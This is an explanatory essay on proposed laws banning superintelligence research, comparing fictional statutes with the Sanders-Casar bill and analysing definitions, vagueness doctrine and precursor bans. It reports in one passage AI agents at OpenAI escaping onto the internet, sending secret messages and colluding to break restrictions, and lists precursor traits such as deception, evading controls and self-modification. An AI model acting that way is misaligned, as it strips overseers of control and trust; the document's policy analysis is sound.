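# Laws that ban AI research and how they treat work that stops just short of the ban

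## What it means to outlaw AI research

A law that outlaws AI research makes some part of developing artificial intelligence an offence, whether or not the work has harmed anyone. Members of the US Congress proposed bills of this kind in 2025 and 2026, and a proposed treaty would extend such a ban internationally. Most of these proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, though some define the word more broadly. As of December 2026, none is in force.

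Laws that ban AI research are hard to draft because harmless and alarming AI systems come out of the same laboratories and are built with much the same methods and chips. A criminal statute has to separate them clearly enough for researchers to know, before starting a project, whether it is a crime. Science-fiction writers ran into this problem years before legislators did, and two of their imagined statutes are useful because each fails in a way that a real one could.

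### Two statutes from video games

In *Mass Effect*, a series of science-fiction games, an interstellar government called the Citadel Council outlaws artificial intelligence but allows a lesser technology. The games' encyclopedia, the codex, which the fan-run Mass Effect Wiki reproduces, defines an AI as a self-aware computing system that can learn and make its own decisions. Such systems are "technically illegal" in Citadel space. A "virtual intelligence", or VI, is interface software that may give "a convincing emulation of sentience" but is not self-aware and can neither learn nor act on its own. Any software retailer sells VIs. Despite the ban, four corporations hold licences to develop AI for research by the year 2183, according to the wiki. Anyone else who does AI research risks punishment. The human Alliance faced heavy fines and censure when illegal AI research came to light at Sidon,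 one of its facilities.

The ban exists because of a race of machines called the geth. The quarians, one of the game's alien species, built them for labour and war about three centuries before the main story. According to Fextralife, another fan wiki, they were designed as VIs "as advanced as possible while remaining non-sentient". According to the codex's account of geth technology, also in the Mass Effect Wiki, three robots on a wireless network could do many tasks better as a single mind than as three separate ones. The geth relied increasingly on such networks, until the networks "reached a critical mass of processing" and became conscious without any engineer upgrading them past the original design. The quarians tried to exterminate the geth and lost the war, and the rest of the galaxy responded by suppressing AI through law.

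The ban came after the geth, and it would probably fail to prevent their creation a second time. Each robot would run software that is legal to sell, and neither of the codex's definitions mentions networks. The offence would begin only when consciousness appeared, at a moment no engineer had chosen, and by then there would be little left to prevent. The definitions also leave a gap, because an AI is self-aware and can learn, while a VI can do neither. The early geth fit neither definition, since they ran adaptive learning programs but were not self-aware, and their makers never meant them to have more than the trainable reasoning of an animal.

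*Star Citizen*, an online space-flight game, has a far broader law. *AI Research and Production Restriction Act*, an article on Roberts Space Industries' official site for the game, says the law defines AI as "any software or hardware that can convincingly imitate intelligent Human behavior". The Senate of a future human empire can approve or refuse any research on AI under this definition. The law bars the government from funding such research and bans the sale of products that show signs of AI. Offenders face 15 to 20 years in prison. Critics within the game's world complain that the definition has held back better spacecraft autopilots and interactive toy companies.

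The Senate's definition is broad, but it plausibly has gaps, as the Council's does. Three disasters led to the Act. A fleet of self-driving cars and buses killed 113 people, a machine managing the atmosphere of Mars made a miscalculation that destroyed the atmosphere and killed more than 4,800, and a colony ship controlled by an AI named Janus disappeared with over 5,000 aboard. Janus could hold a conversation and would certainly fall under the definition. The Mars machine made minute atmospheric adjustments much faster than any person could, and it is hard to say which human behaviour it was imitating, so a court could read the Act as covering a talking doll but not this machine.

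### Three questions for any ban

A ban on AI research raises three questions: what exactly the law forbids, what status it gives to work that stops just short of that, and who can tell which side of the line a given system is on. Neither fictional statute resolves all three well, and the real proposals have to resolve them too.

The two statutes define the forbidden research differently. The Council's definition is based on the feared property itself, a machine with a mind of its own, while the Senate's is based on an outward sign. A definition based on the inner property stays close to the purpose of the law but may be impossible to apply, whereas a sign is easier to observe but may have little to do with the danger.

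The quarians' design brief describes what can be called near-limit work, which is development planned to stay just inside a legal limit while coming close to what the limit was meant to prevent. Such work need not be dishonest. A VI that is almost an AI is a better product than one that isn't, so developers have a commercial reason to approach the limit, and banning AI while leaving the market in VIs free does not remove that reason. Legislators could extend the ban, but other work would then fall just inside the new limit. They could also allow the closest work under supervision. *Star Citizen*'s government eventually does something like this by granting waivers to research institutions on condition that they make all their results public and free to use.

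According to the *Mass Effect* codex, a VI can convincingly emulate sentience, so the Council's officials cannot settle whether a machine is legal by talking to it. The stories do include an AI detector, which the Mass Effect Wiki describes as "supposedly working". In *Star Citizen*, the doubt starts earlier, because nobody ever established that Janus caused the loss of the colony ship. Secrecy around AI there also allowed the government to conduct its own dangerous research out of public view, according to Roberts Space Industries. An inspector who answers to the government may be badly placed to catch that kind of breach.

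### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what is legal, usually with a number or a list, while a standard states a purpose or a quality and leaves a judge or an agency to apply it. For example, a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and the duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard.

Rules and standards each have a drawback that shows in work near the limit. A driver doing 49 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone is within the speed limit, however wet the road. A rule like this gives fair warning, but it also shows people exactly how far they can go. A standard is harder to creep up to, because nobody knows quite where it begins. For the same reason, a careful person may stay much further away than the legislature intended, or may cross the line in good faith. That matters more when the penalty is prison than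 when it is a fine. The word "convincingly" in *Star Citizen*'s Act is a standard, and breaching it carries up to 20 years in prison, but it is unclear whom the imitation must convince and for how long.

Rules usually depend on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger the law is about. A fairground, for example, uses height to decide who may ride a roller coaster, because height is quick to check and roughly tracks whether the safety bar will hold. A popular proxy in AI law is the amount of computation used to train a model. A proxy tends to work best when nobody is trying to get around it, but engineers can redesign a system to suit a statute, and the redesign may change the measured quantity without changing the danger much.

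When a law's proxy for a danger does not match the danger itself, the law is over-inclusive where it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive where it misses harmful ones. Suppose a swimming pool closes its deep end to everyone under twelve to prevent drownings. The rule keeps out a ten-year-old who swims for a club and lets in an adult who cannot swim. Raising the age to sixteen would shut out more good swimmers and still let in the adult. A swimming test would reduce both errors, but somebody would have to run it. Legislators repeatedly face the same choice in AI law. They can move an existing line, which mostly trades one error for the other, or they can look for a better measure, which would require money and expertise and may not exist yet.

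Finally, a prohibition forbids an activity outright, whereas regulation allows it on conditions such as reporting or a licence. For example, a town that lets residents light garden bonfires if they get a permit and keep a hose nearby is regulating bonfires, not prohibiting them. The difference can be smaller in practice. *Star Citizen*'s Act is formally an approval system, yet it has effectively ended the production and use of AI across the empire. The Council's ban, by contrast, coexists with four licensed companies. The Council also tolerates medi-gel, a healing ointment that technically breaks its laws against genetic engineering and has proved "far too useful to ban". To tell a prohibition from regulation, it is better to check whether somebody who meets the law's published conditions can expect permission than to rely on the law's title.

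### Where things stand in December 2026

Much of the present debate goes back to a public statement of 22 October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had endorsed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, and judged the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

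The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are standards, and the statement doesn't specify how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus, whether an opinion poll would be enough to show buy-in or a vote would be necessary, or who would announce that either condition had been met.

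A short paragraph of context accompanies the sentence. The blogger thezvi, who writes that he signed the statement, reprints the paragraph in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and gives the statement's purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. The vagueness does little harm for that purpose, but it would do a great deal in a criminal statute. The paragraph also welcomes "innovative AI tools" but doesn't specify where a very capable tool ends and superintelligence begins. A company that kept improving its tools could do near-limit work for years without anyone, including the company, being sure of it.

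The proposals of 2025 and 2026 each try to draw the missing line between banned and permitted work in a different place. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would define the forbidden system by what it can do, and the Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that shows certain warning signs or improves itself. A draft treaty would apply at an earlier stage and ban some of the research itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Their bill is unlikely to pass soon, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which noted that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree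 on much milder measures and that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight.

Most AI laws already in force set conditions on development rather than ban it. Statutes in the European Union and California use thresholds of computing power to decide which developers of advanced AI models have the heaviest duties. Developers above the threshold may continue their work if they meet the conditions.

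### The main reasons for and against

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a system that outthinks people, and that a mistake with one could be irreversible. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in a personal capacity, said in a statement quoted by Cappelletti that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. If they are right, licensing is a poor substitute for a ban, because a licensing agency has to know what safe development looks like.

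One objection to a ban is that it would lose benefits. Even the signatories of the 2025 statement expect AI tools to bring great gains in health and prosperity, and a ban that covers too much would forfeit some of them. A perfectly drawn ban would still give up whatever superintelligence might do for medicine or science. Other critics doubt the danger. Axios reports the view that talk of doom is a form of hype for the AI industry, and that society should attend to the technology's effects on a human scale.

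The other main objection is that rivals may not stop. A national ban binds only the developers within its reach, so it could let a foreign competitor, perhaps a less careful one, take the lead without reducing the danger. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* responds by including international agreements and export controls in the plan. That response is reasonable if other governments can be persuaded and their compliance checked, but weak otherwise.

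## Defining the forbidden system by what it can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would make a system illegal because of what it can do, whatever its design. This definition targets the danger directly, since people fear superintelligence for what it could do. But abilities are hard to measure, and a developer could go to prison based on the measurement.

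### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

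Companies would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would also monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Another provision would ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

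The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Even some people who share the sponsors' worries oppose it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that he was open to a temporary pause, perhaps one of several years, but thought a permanent and unilateral ban went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. The definition also matters more in a permanent ban than in a pause, because a bad one would stay in force until Congress amended it.

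### How the sponsors and the press describe the definition

The definition has two alternatives, or limbs, and a system that meets either one is a superintelligence. The first compares the system with people, and the second concerns its power to do catastrophic harm. Descriptions of both have varied. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September with a summary and a press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which differed from each other. Three weeks later, journalists described the introduced text in different words again.

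| Account | Comparison with humans | How broad | Second limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September | "surpass" | Not specified | Can overthrow human governments |
| Cappelletti, 23 September | Exceeds | Not specified | Can plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
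| Roll Call, 23 September | Exceeds | "across domains" | Can destroy humanity |
| Stan, 25 September | Beats | "most domains or tasks" | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

Some of this variation comes from journalists paraphrasing, but the difference between "match" and "exceed" matters. As Roll Call notes, superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, the first limb also bans AI that only matches humans, which a reader who knew only the bill's title would not expect.

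If the operative word is "exceed", a system exactly level with people is legal. This probably matters less than it seems, because tests of AI are rarely precise enough to separate equal from slightly better, and the same model can land on either side in two runs. None of the five accounts mentions a margin by which the system must exceed people, but the description that accompanied the public statement of October 2025 requires the system to exceed the best people by a margin on nearly every task.

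The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft treaty is also narrower. It reserves the term superintelligence for AI so far above human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In effect, a system has to meet a stronger version of both parts of the bill's definition. An AI that did most office work as well as a competent employee would meet the first part of the definition in the Sanders and Casar summary but not the treaty's definition. The treaty can use a narrow definition because it also restricts computing power and research, and those restrictions can apply before anyone builds a superintelligence.

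An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, falls somewhere in between because its definition combines a human-level comparison with two other traits. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the systems of concern can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get round human control. The bill would also use its definition for a milder purpose. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would set up a testing programme to help Congress assess how likely superintelligence is, and to propose options for oversight that could include nationalisation. A loose definition does limited damage in a research programme, where evaluators can report that a system is a doubtful case, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit.

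### Systems that someone could easily modify

In the sponsors' summary, the first limb covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The second half of that phrase is useful because, without it, a developer could build a superintelligence, train it to refuse difficult requests, and argue that the system on sale doesn't exhibit those capabilities. Removing the refusals can be much easier than building the system.

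It is hard to decide what counts as a modification and for whom it must be easy. Engineers can improve a finished model by training it a little more on examples of one task, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or giving it more time to work on each problem. A laboratory's own staff might do any of these in an afternoon, but an ordinary customer might not be able to do any of them. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded, thousands of people outside the laboratory can also try to modify it.

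How easy a model is to modify also changes over time. Suppose a company trains a model in 2027 that falls clearly short of the first limb, and in 2029 a university group publishes a cheap method that raises it above human level. The model is now easy to modify, although nobody has changed it. If the company kept offering it to customers, it could count as deploying a superintelligence from the day the method was published. A drafter could avoid this by specifying that ease is judged as of the date of training, but then the law would not cover old models that had become dangerous.

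### Systems that could disempower humanity

Having two limbs is useful because the second includes no comparison with human performance, so it can cover a specialised system that the first misses. An AI that was poor at most tasks but able to bring down all large power grids and keep them down might qualify under the second limb.

The sponsors' summary, however, extends disempowerment to "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is far easier than disempowering humanity. A system that ran an effective disinformation campaign before an election would arguably undermine the government. Given the surrounding words, a judge would probably interpret "undermining" as something close to overthrow, but a developer who relied on that would be taking a risk.

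Nobody can safely test the ability directly. Evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network or carries out a long project without help, and infer from the results what it could do to the world. That inference depends partly on facts outside the model, such as how well utilities protect their control systems and how many copies of the model are running, so a model that meets the definition could stop meeting it once defences improve. The summary requires the capability to "plan and execute", so a chatbot that can write a plausible plan for a coup but can't carry it out should be legal.

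Neither limb closely follows the sponsors' stated aim, which Sanders described as banning systems "that humanity cannot fully control". His office's press release emphasises an incident that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, programs that work through tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Agents can do all this without matching people across a broad range of tasks or being able to overthrow a government. The precursor list covers part of this gap. Meanwhile, the first limb would ban a human-level system even if it always obeyed its operators. A definition based directly on control would fit the aim better, though control may be even harder to measure than capability.

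### Are the models of late 2026 already illegal?

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, and if "match" is the operative word, the first part of the definition would have covered a released product before Congress received the bill.

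Some test results support him. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a solver can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. In November a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% with the standard one. The gap between the two scores could lead to a dispute over the words "can easily be modified". A prosecutor would argue that changing the setup is an easy modification, and the defence would argue that the setup is a separate piece of engineering and not part of the model.

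Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, have also risen quickly. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from a previous high of 169. For legal purposes this is weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI-3 result, because the index compares models with one another and no point on its scale marks human performance. A record score can show that a model is the most capable yet, but not that it matches people.

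Other results suggest that AI systems are still some way from meeting the first limb. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and the model that had completed ARC-AGI-3 scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

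On this evidence, the leading models plausibly meet the first limb if "a broad range" means a large number of tasks, and plausibly don't if it means most of what people do with their minds. More testing would not resolve this, because the disagreement is mainly about what the phrase means.

### Which tasks, which humans and whose test

To apply the first limb, somebody has to draw up a list of tasks, and how they divide it can decide the result. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains of equal weight and finds that a model matches people in six of them, which is most. An expert for the defence then divides two of the four failed domains, say research judgement and project management, into five parts each, and the model fails every part. The same model now matches people in only six of 18 entries, which is not most. Weighting the tasks by economic value or danger would make the count less arbitrary,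 but a legislature or an agency would have to choose the weights.

The choice of which humans to compare a system with matters as much. No single person works at a professional level in medicine, contract law, chess and Danish translation, so a law that used one typical adult for comparison would ban systems fairly early, much sooner than a law that used the best specialist in each field. On TASTE, for example, most adults would presumably do little better than guessing, because they have never read a research proposal about AI safety. A model that scored 60% on its 92 pairs might therefore do better than a typical adult but worse than an expert.

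Who runs the test also matters. Developers know their own models best, but under this law they would have a strong reason to want low scores. They could get them without faking results, by allowing a model one attempt where it needs five, or by withholding tools that any customer would connect. The new department would have no such incentive, and monitoring at all stages should give it access to the models, but it would need enough skilled staff to get the best performance out of systems that even their developers don't fully understand. If a case went to trial, each side would present its own experts and tests, and a jury would still have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition.

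### Capabilities that appear only after training

When a law bans AI systems based on what they can do, developers often cannot check whether a model is forbidden until they have made it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that it makes fewer errors on its training examples. Engineers can forecast the average error fairly well from the amount of computing power and data, but it is much harder to forecast which skills will come with a lower error.

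*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that part of the reason is arithmetic. Many tasks require a model to get a long series of steps right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it completes a task of *k* steps with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. On a task of 100 steps, a model that is 90% reliable on each step succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time. Steady progress on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability on the whole task. A developer who tracked the reliability of single steps could see the change coming, but would need to know in advance which steps to track.

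Some capabilities are also discovered only well after training, when users find better instructions or connect new tools. So a company could start a project in good faith and learn only from testing the finished system that it has developed a superintelligence. By then, it would already have done what the law forbids. The honest next step would be to tell the department, which would supervise removing the capability or destroying the system. But the company would also be admitting to the forbidden act, and the sponsors' summary includes no protection for a developer who comes forward.

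Testing during training would reduce this problem, because developers can save and examine a model at intervals. When the department reviews plans, it could require such tests and set a score at which training must stop. That would turn part of the ban into a licensing scheme based on a rule, which is probably an improvement for developers who want to comply. The tests would not help with capabilities that emerge later through new tools.

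### The argument from fair notice

The most serious legal objection to a capability ban is that people cannot tell what it forbids. The argument goes as follows:

1. A criminal law must make clear what it forbids, so that people can obey it.
2. Phrases such as "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks do not make this clear.
3. A court should therefore strike down the ban as void for vagueness.

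The first premise is settled law in the United States, where courts derive it from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The classic case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), is a close parallel. An Oklahoma statute made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" of the work. The Supreme Court struck it down because employers in any area paid a range of wages and nobody could tell where a locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" also covers a range, and "a broad range of domains" has no clearer boundary than a locality does.

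Vague laws also give too much discretion to the people who enforce them. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was good enough. A prosecutor who could choose among dozens of AI tests and several human comparison groups would have similar freedom to decide which company to charge.

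The second premise is harder to establish. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court said that a law is vague when it leaves unclear which fact must be proved ("the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is"), not when that fact is merely hard to prove. The first limb doesn't settle which fact matters. If the bill named 50 tests and a score on each, everyone would know what the prosecution had to show, even though measuring a model might be expensive and contentious.

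*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests that some parts of the definition are more vulnerable than others. The Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose past crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk. But the Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to actual conduct. By that reasoning, comparing an actual model with actual people is relatively safe. The phrase "can easily be modified" is weaker because a jury has to picture a version of the system that may never have existed. The second limb also requires the jury to imagine a conflict between that system and humanity.

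Del Schlangen objects more broadly in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. That is accurate, but such bans are not unusual. Laws against drunk driving or possessing explosives also apply before anyone gets hurt, and most people accept them because the harm would be serious and hard to reverse. The objection is stronger when the law is also vague, because while a driver who has had six drinks has a fair idea whether he is over the limit, the developer of a new model may not know whether it is banned.

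### Recklessness

The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, adds that disregarding the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A developer could therefore be guilty without wanting to build a superintelligence or knowing that it had built one.

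The recklessness standard makes the vagueness problem worse. Courts tolerate unclear laws more readily when they punish only knowing violations, because a person who knows he is breaking the law can hardly complain that he had no warning. Recklessness gives less protection. Most people at a leading laboratory are aware of some risk that the next model will match human performance, and many of them are working towards it. Almost any large project would involve a conscious risk, and guilt would depend on whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Suppose a company's forecasters put the chance that a new model will meet the first limb at 5%. A jury would have to decide whether 5% is substantial, as well as what the first limb means.

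The case for including recklessness is still strong. Because developers learn a model's capabilities late, a law limited to intentional violations would rarely apply to them before the damage was done. A company could also escape liability by not testing, since it could truthfully claim that it didn't know. A narrower law could punish recklessness only where a developer skipped required tests or kept training a model after it reached a warning score, so that developers would know which risks they must not take.

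### Replies to the fair-notice argument

One reply is that the new department can settle the meaning through its rules. Congress may let an agency supply the details of a crime. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld charges against men who grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit that the agriculture secretary's rules required. The department's rules would take time, but the pause would apply in the meantime, and it rests on a number that developers can calculate. After the pause, a company could ask the department about its plan before starting. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court noted that businesses can often clarify a rule's meaning by asking the regulator.

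The reply works best if Congress expressly gives the department power to define superintelligence. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. Without that express power, a developer could rely on the department's definition and then have a judge adopt a wider one.

Defenders of the bill can also point out that criminal law is full of broad standards. People go to prison for negligent homicide and for unreasonable restraints of trade. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case against turpentine traders, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) supports the defenders even more. A rule told drivers carrying dangerous loads to avoid tunnels and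 crowded streets "so far as practicable", and a company's truck full of flammable liquid exploded in the Holland Tunnel. The Court upheld the rule and thought it fair that anyone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line.

A laboratory that sets out to build the most capable system the law allows is in much the same position as that trucking company. The comparison is limited, though, because the rule in *Boyce* punished only knowing violations. Juries judging negligence or unfair trade can also draw on long experience of how careful drivers and honest traders behave, and nobody has comparable experience of what a careful developer of near-human AI does. Agency guidance and a few years of decided cases could supply some of it, but the first defendants would be judged before the standard was clear.

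The last reply is that the definition is clear enough about today's best models, because the sponsors mean to ban them. When they introduced the bill, they said current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason quotes these remarks as evidence that the bill would outlaw existing systems. A critic sees this as a flaw, but a supporter could accept it and argue that every leading laboratory has notice.

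However, the rest of the bill fits poorly with this reading. The bill would pause advanced AI temporarily and later grant charters to companies that build it. If every leading model were already a superintelligence, the permanent ban would cover them all, leaving little for the charters to authorise. Casar also told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Courts generally try to read a statute so that each part has some effect, so a judge would have reason to conclude that some systems above the 10^25 threshold are not superintelligence, but developers still wouldn't know where the boundary is.

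A court that found the ban's wording too vague would not have to strike the ban down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a vague fraud statute by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. A court could likewise limit this ban to systems far above human level. Human-level AI would then be legal again unless another provision covered it.

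## Banning the warning signs and self-improving AI

A system that falls well short of superintelligence could still be illegal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Two members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Ro Khanna, have also called for bans on one such trait, recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same.

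### Why ban a warning sign

Laws often punish a step towards a harm as well as the harm itself. Many American states make it a crime to possess burglar's tools, so the police can act before a break-in. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the owner meant to use the tools for a burglary, because tools such as crowbars also have lawful uses.

If the sponsors are right about the danger, the case for acting early is stronger with superintelligence, since prosecuting someone after the event might achieve nothing. Casar, quoted by the political news outlet Narativ, wants a ban so that nobody ever builds machines "beyond humans' ability to shut them down". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also argues against waiting for another warning shot. A precursor ban also leaves some margin for error. Developers often learn what a model can do only after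 training it, and a developer who discovers a precursor late has broken the law but probably hasn't yet built anything uncontrollable.

The size of that margin depends on how quickly superintelligence would follow the warning sign. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of AI to speed up AI research an "especially consequential field to watch". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the fear that automated researchers would improve the design, training methods and data of AI systems, and that the improved systems would then do the next round of research. This process requires no new factories, so progress could outpace society's ability to adapt.

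Such a loop could also slow down. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. Economic models of the loop often combine these two effects in one number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, one doubling of research effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many automated researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but four times the workforce finishes it in half the time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows by only about 41% while the work still doubles, so the next doubling takes about 41% longer.

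A precursor ban is easiest to justify if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement would then come faster than the last and regulators might have only months to respond. If *r* is below 1, they would have more time, and a licensing scheme might be enough. Researchers can't measure *r* by testing a model, so they estimate it from past progress, and the estimate may not hold once AI does most of the research.

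### The precursor list

S. 5493 defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason. That article and Roll Call between them identify five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
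- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

Neither article identifies the sixth trait. The summary by Sanders and Casar calls subverting shutdown commands a dangerous capability, which would fit the list well, but doesn't present it as one of the six.

Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of these traits. This goes further than the ban on superintelligence itself, which covers development and deployment, according to the sponsors' summary. The ban on possession could apply to a student who downloads a model, and the ban on funding could apply to an investor who has never seen one. Deployment includes internal use, which matters for the research trait because a laboratory can automate its own research without selling the model.

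The traits are also dangerous in different ways. A system that automates AI research might produce a superintelligence, so it is a precursor in the ordinary sense. A system that helps to design a chemical weapon is dangerous even if it never leads to a smarter system. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reversed the preference for safe molecules in a model built to find medicines. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. That model plausibly has the weapons trait, but it is a narrow chemistry program and nobody expects it to become a superintelligence.

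Deception raises a similar problem. Pluribus, the poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that beat professional players in 2019, bluffs, which at least on a literal reading is deceiving humans. Pluribus would be illegal if having a listed trait were enough to break the law. The law could instead count a trait only in systems where it could lead to superintelligence. That would make Pluribus legal, but every prosecution would then need evidence about where the trait might lead. A cleaner law would make weapons assistance a separate offence, with its own definition, and limit the precursor list to traits that help a system become more capable or escape control.

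### Two proposals aimed at self-improvement

In early November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" against RSI an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans, according to Reason. He has reason to seek a smaller bill, since S. 5493 would also create a government department. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred back to S. 5493, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest thing to a definition in the bill is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating research.

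Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, on their own, change their main goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Both bans would stay in place until the government has safeguards and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside the laboratories. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

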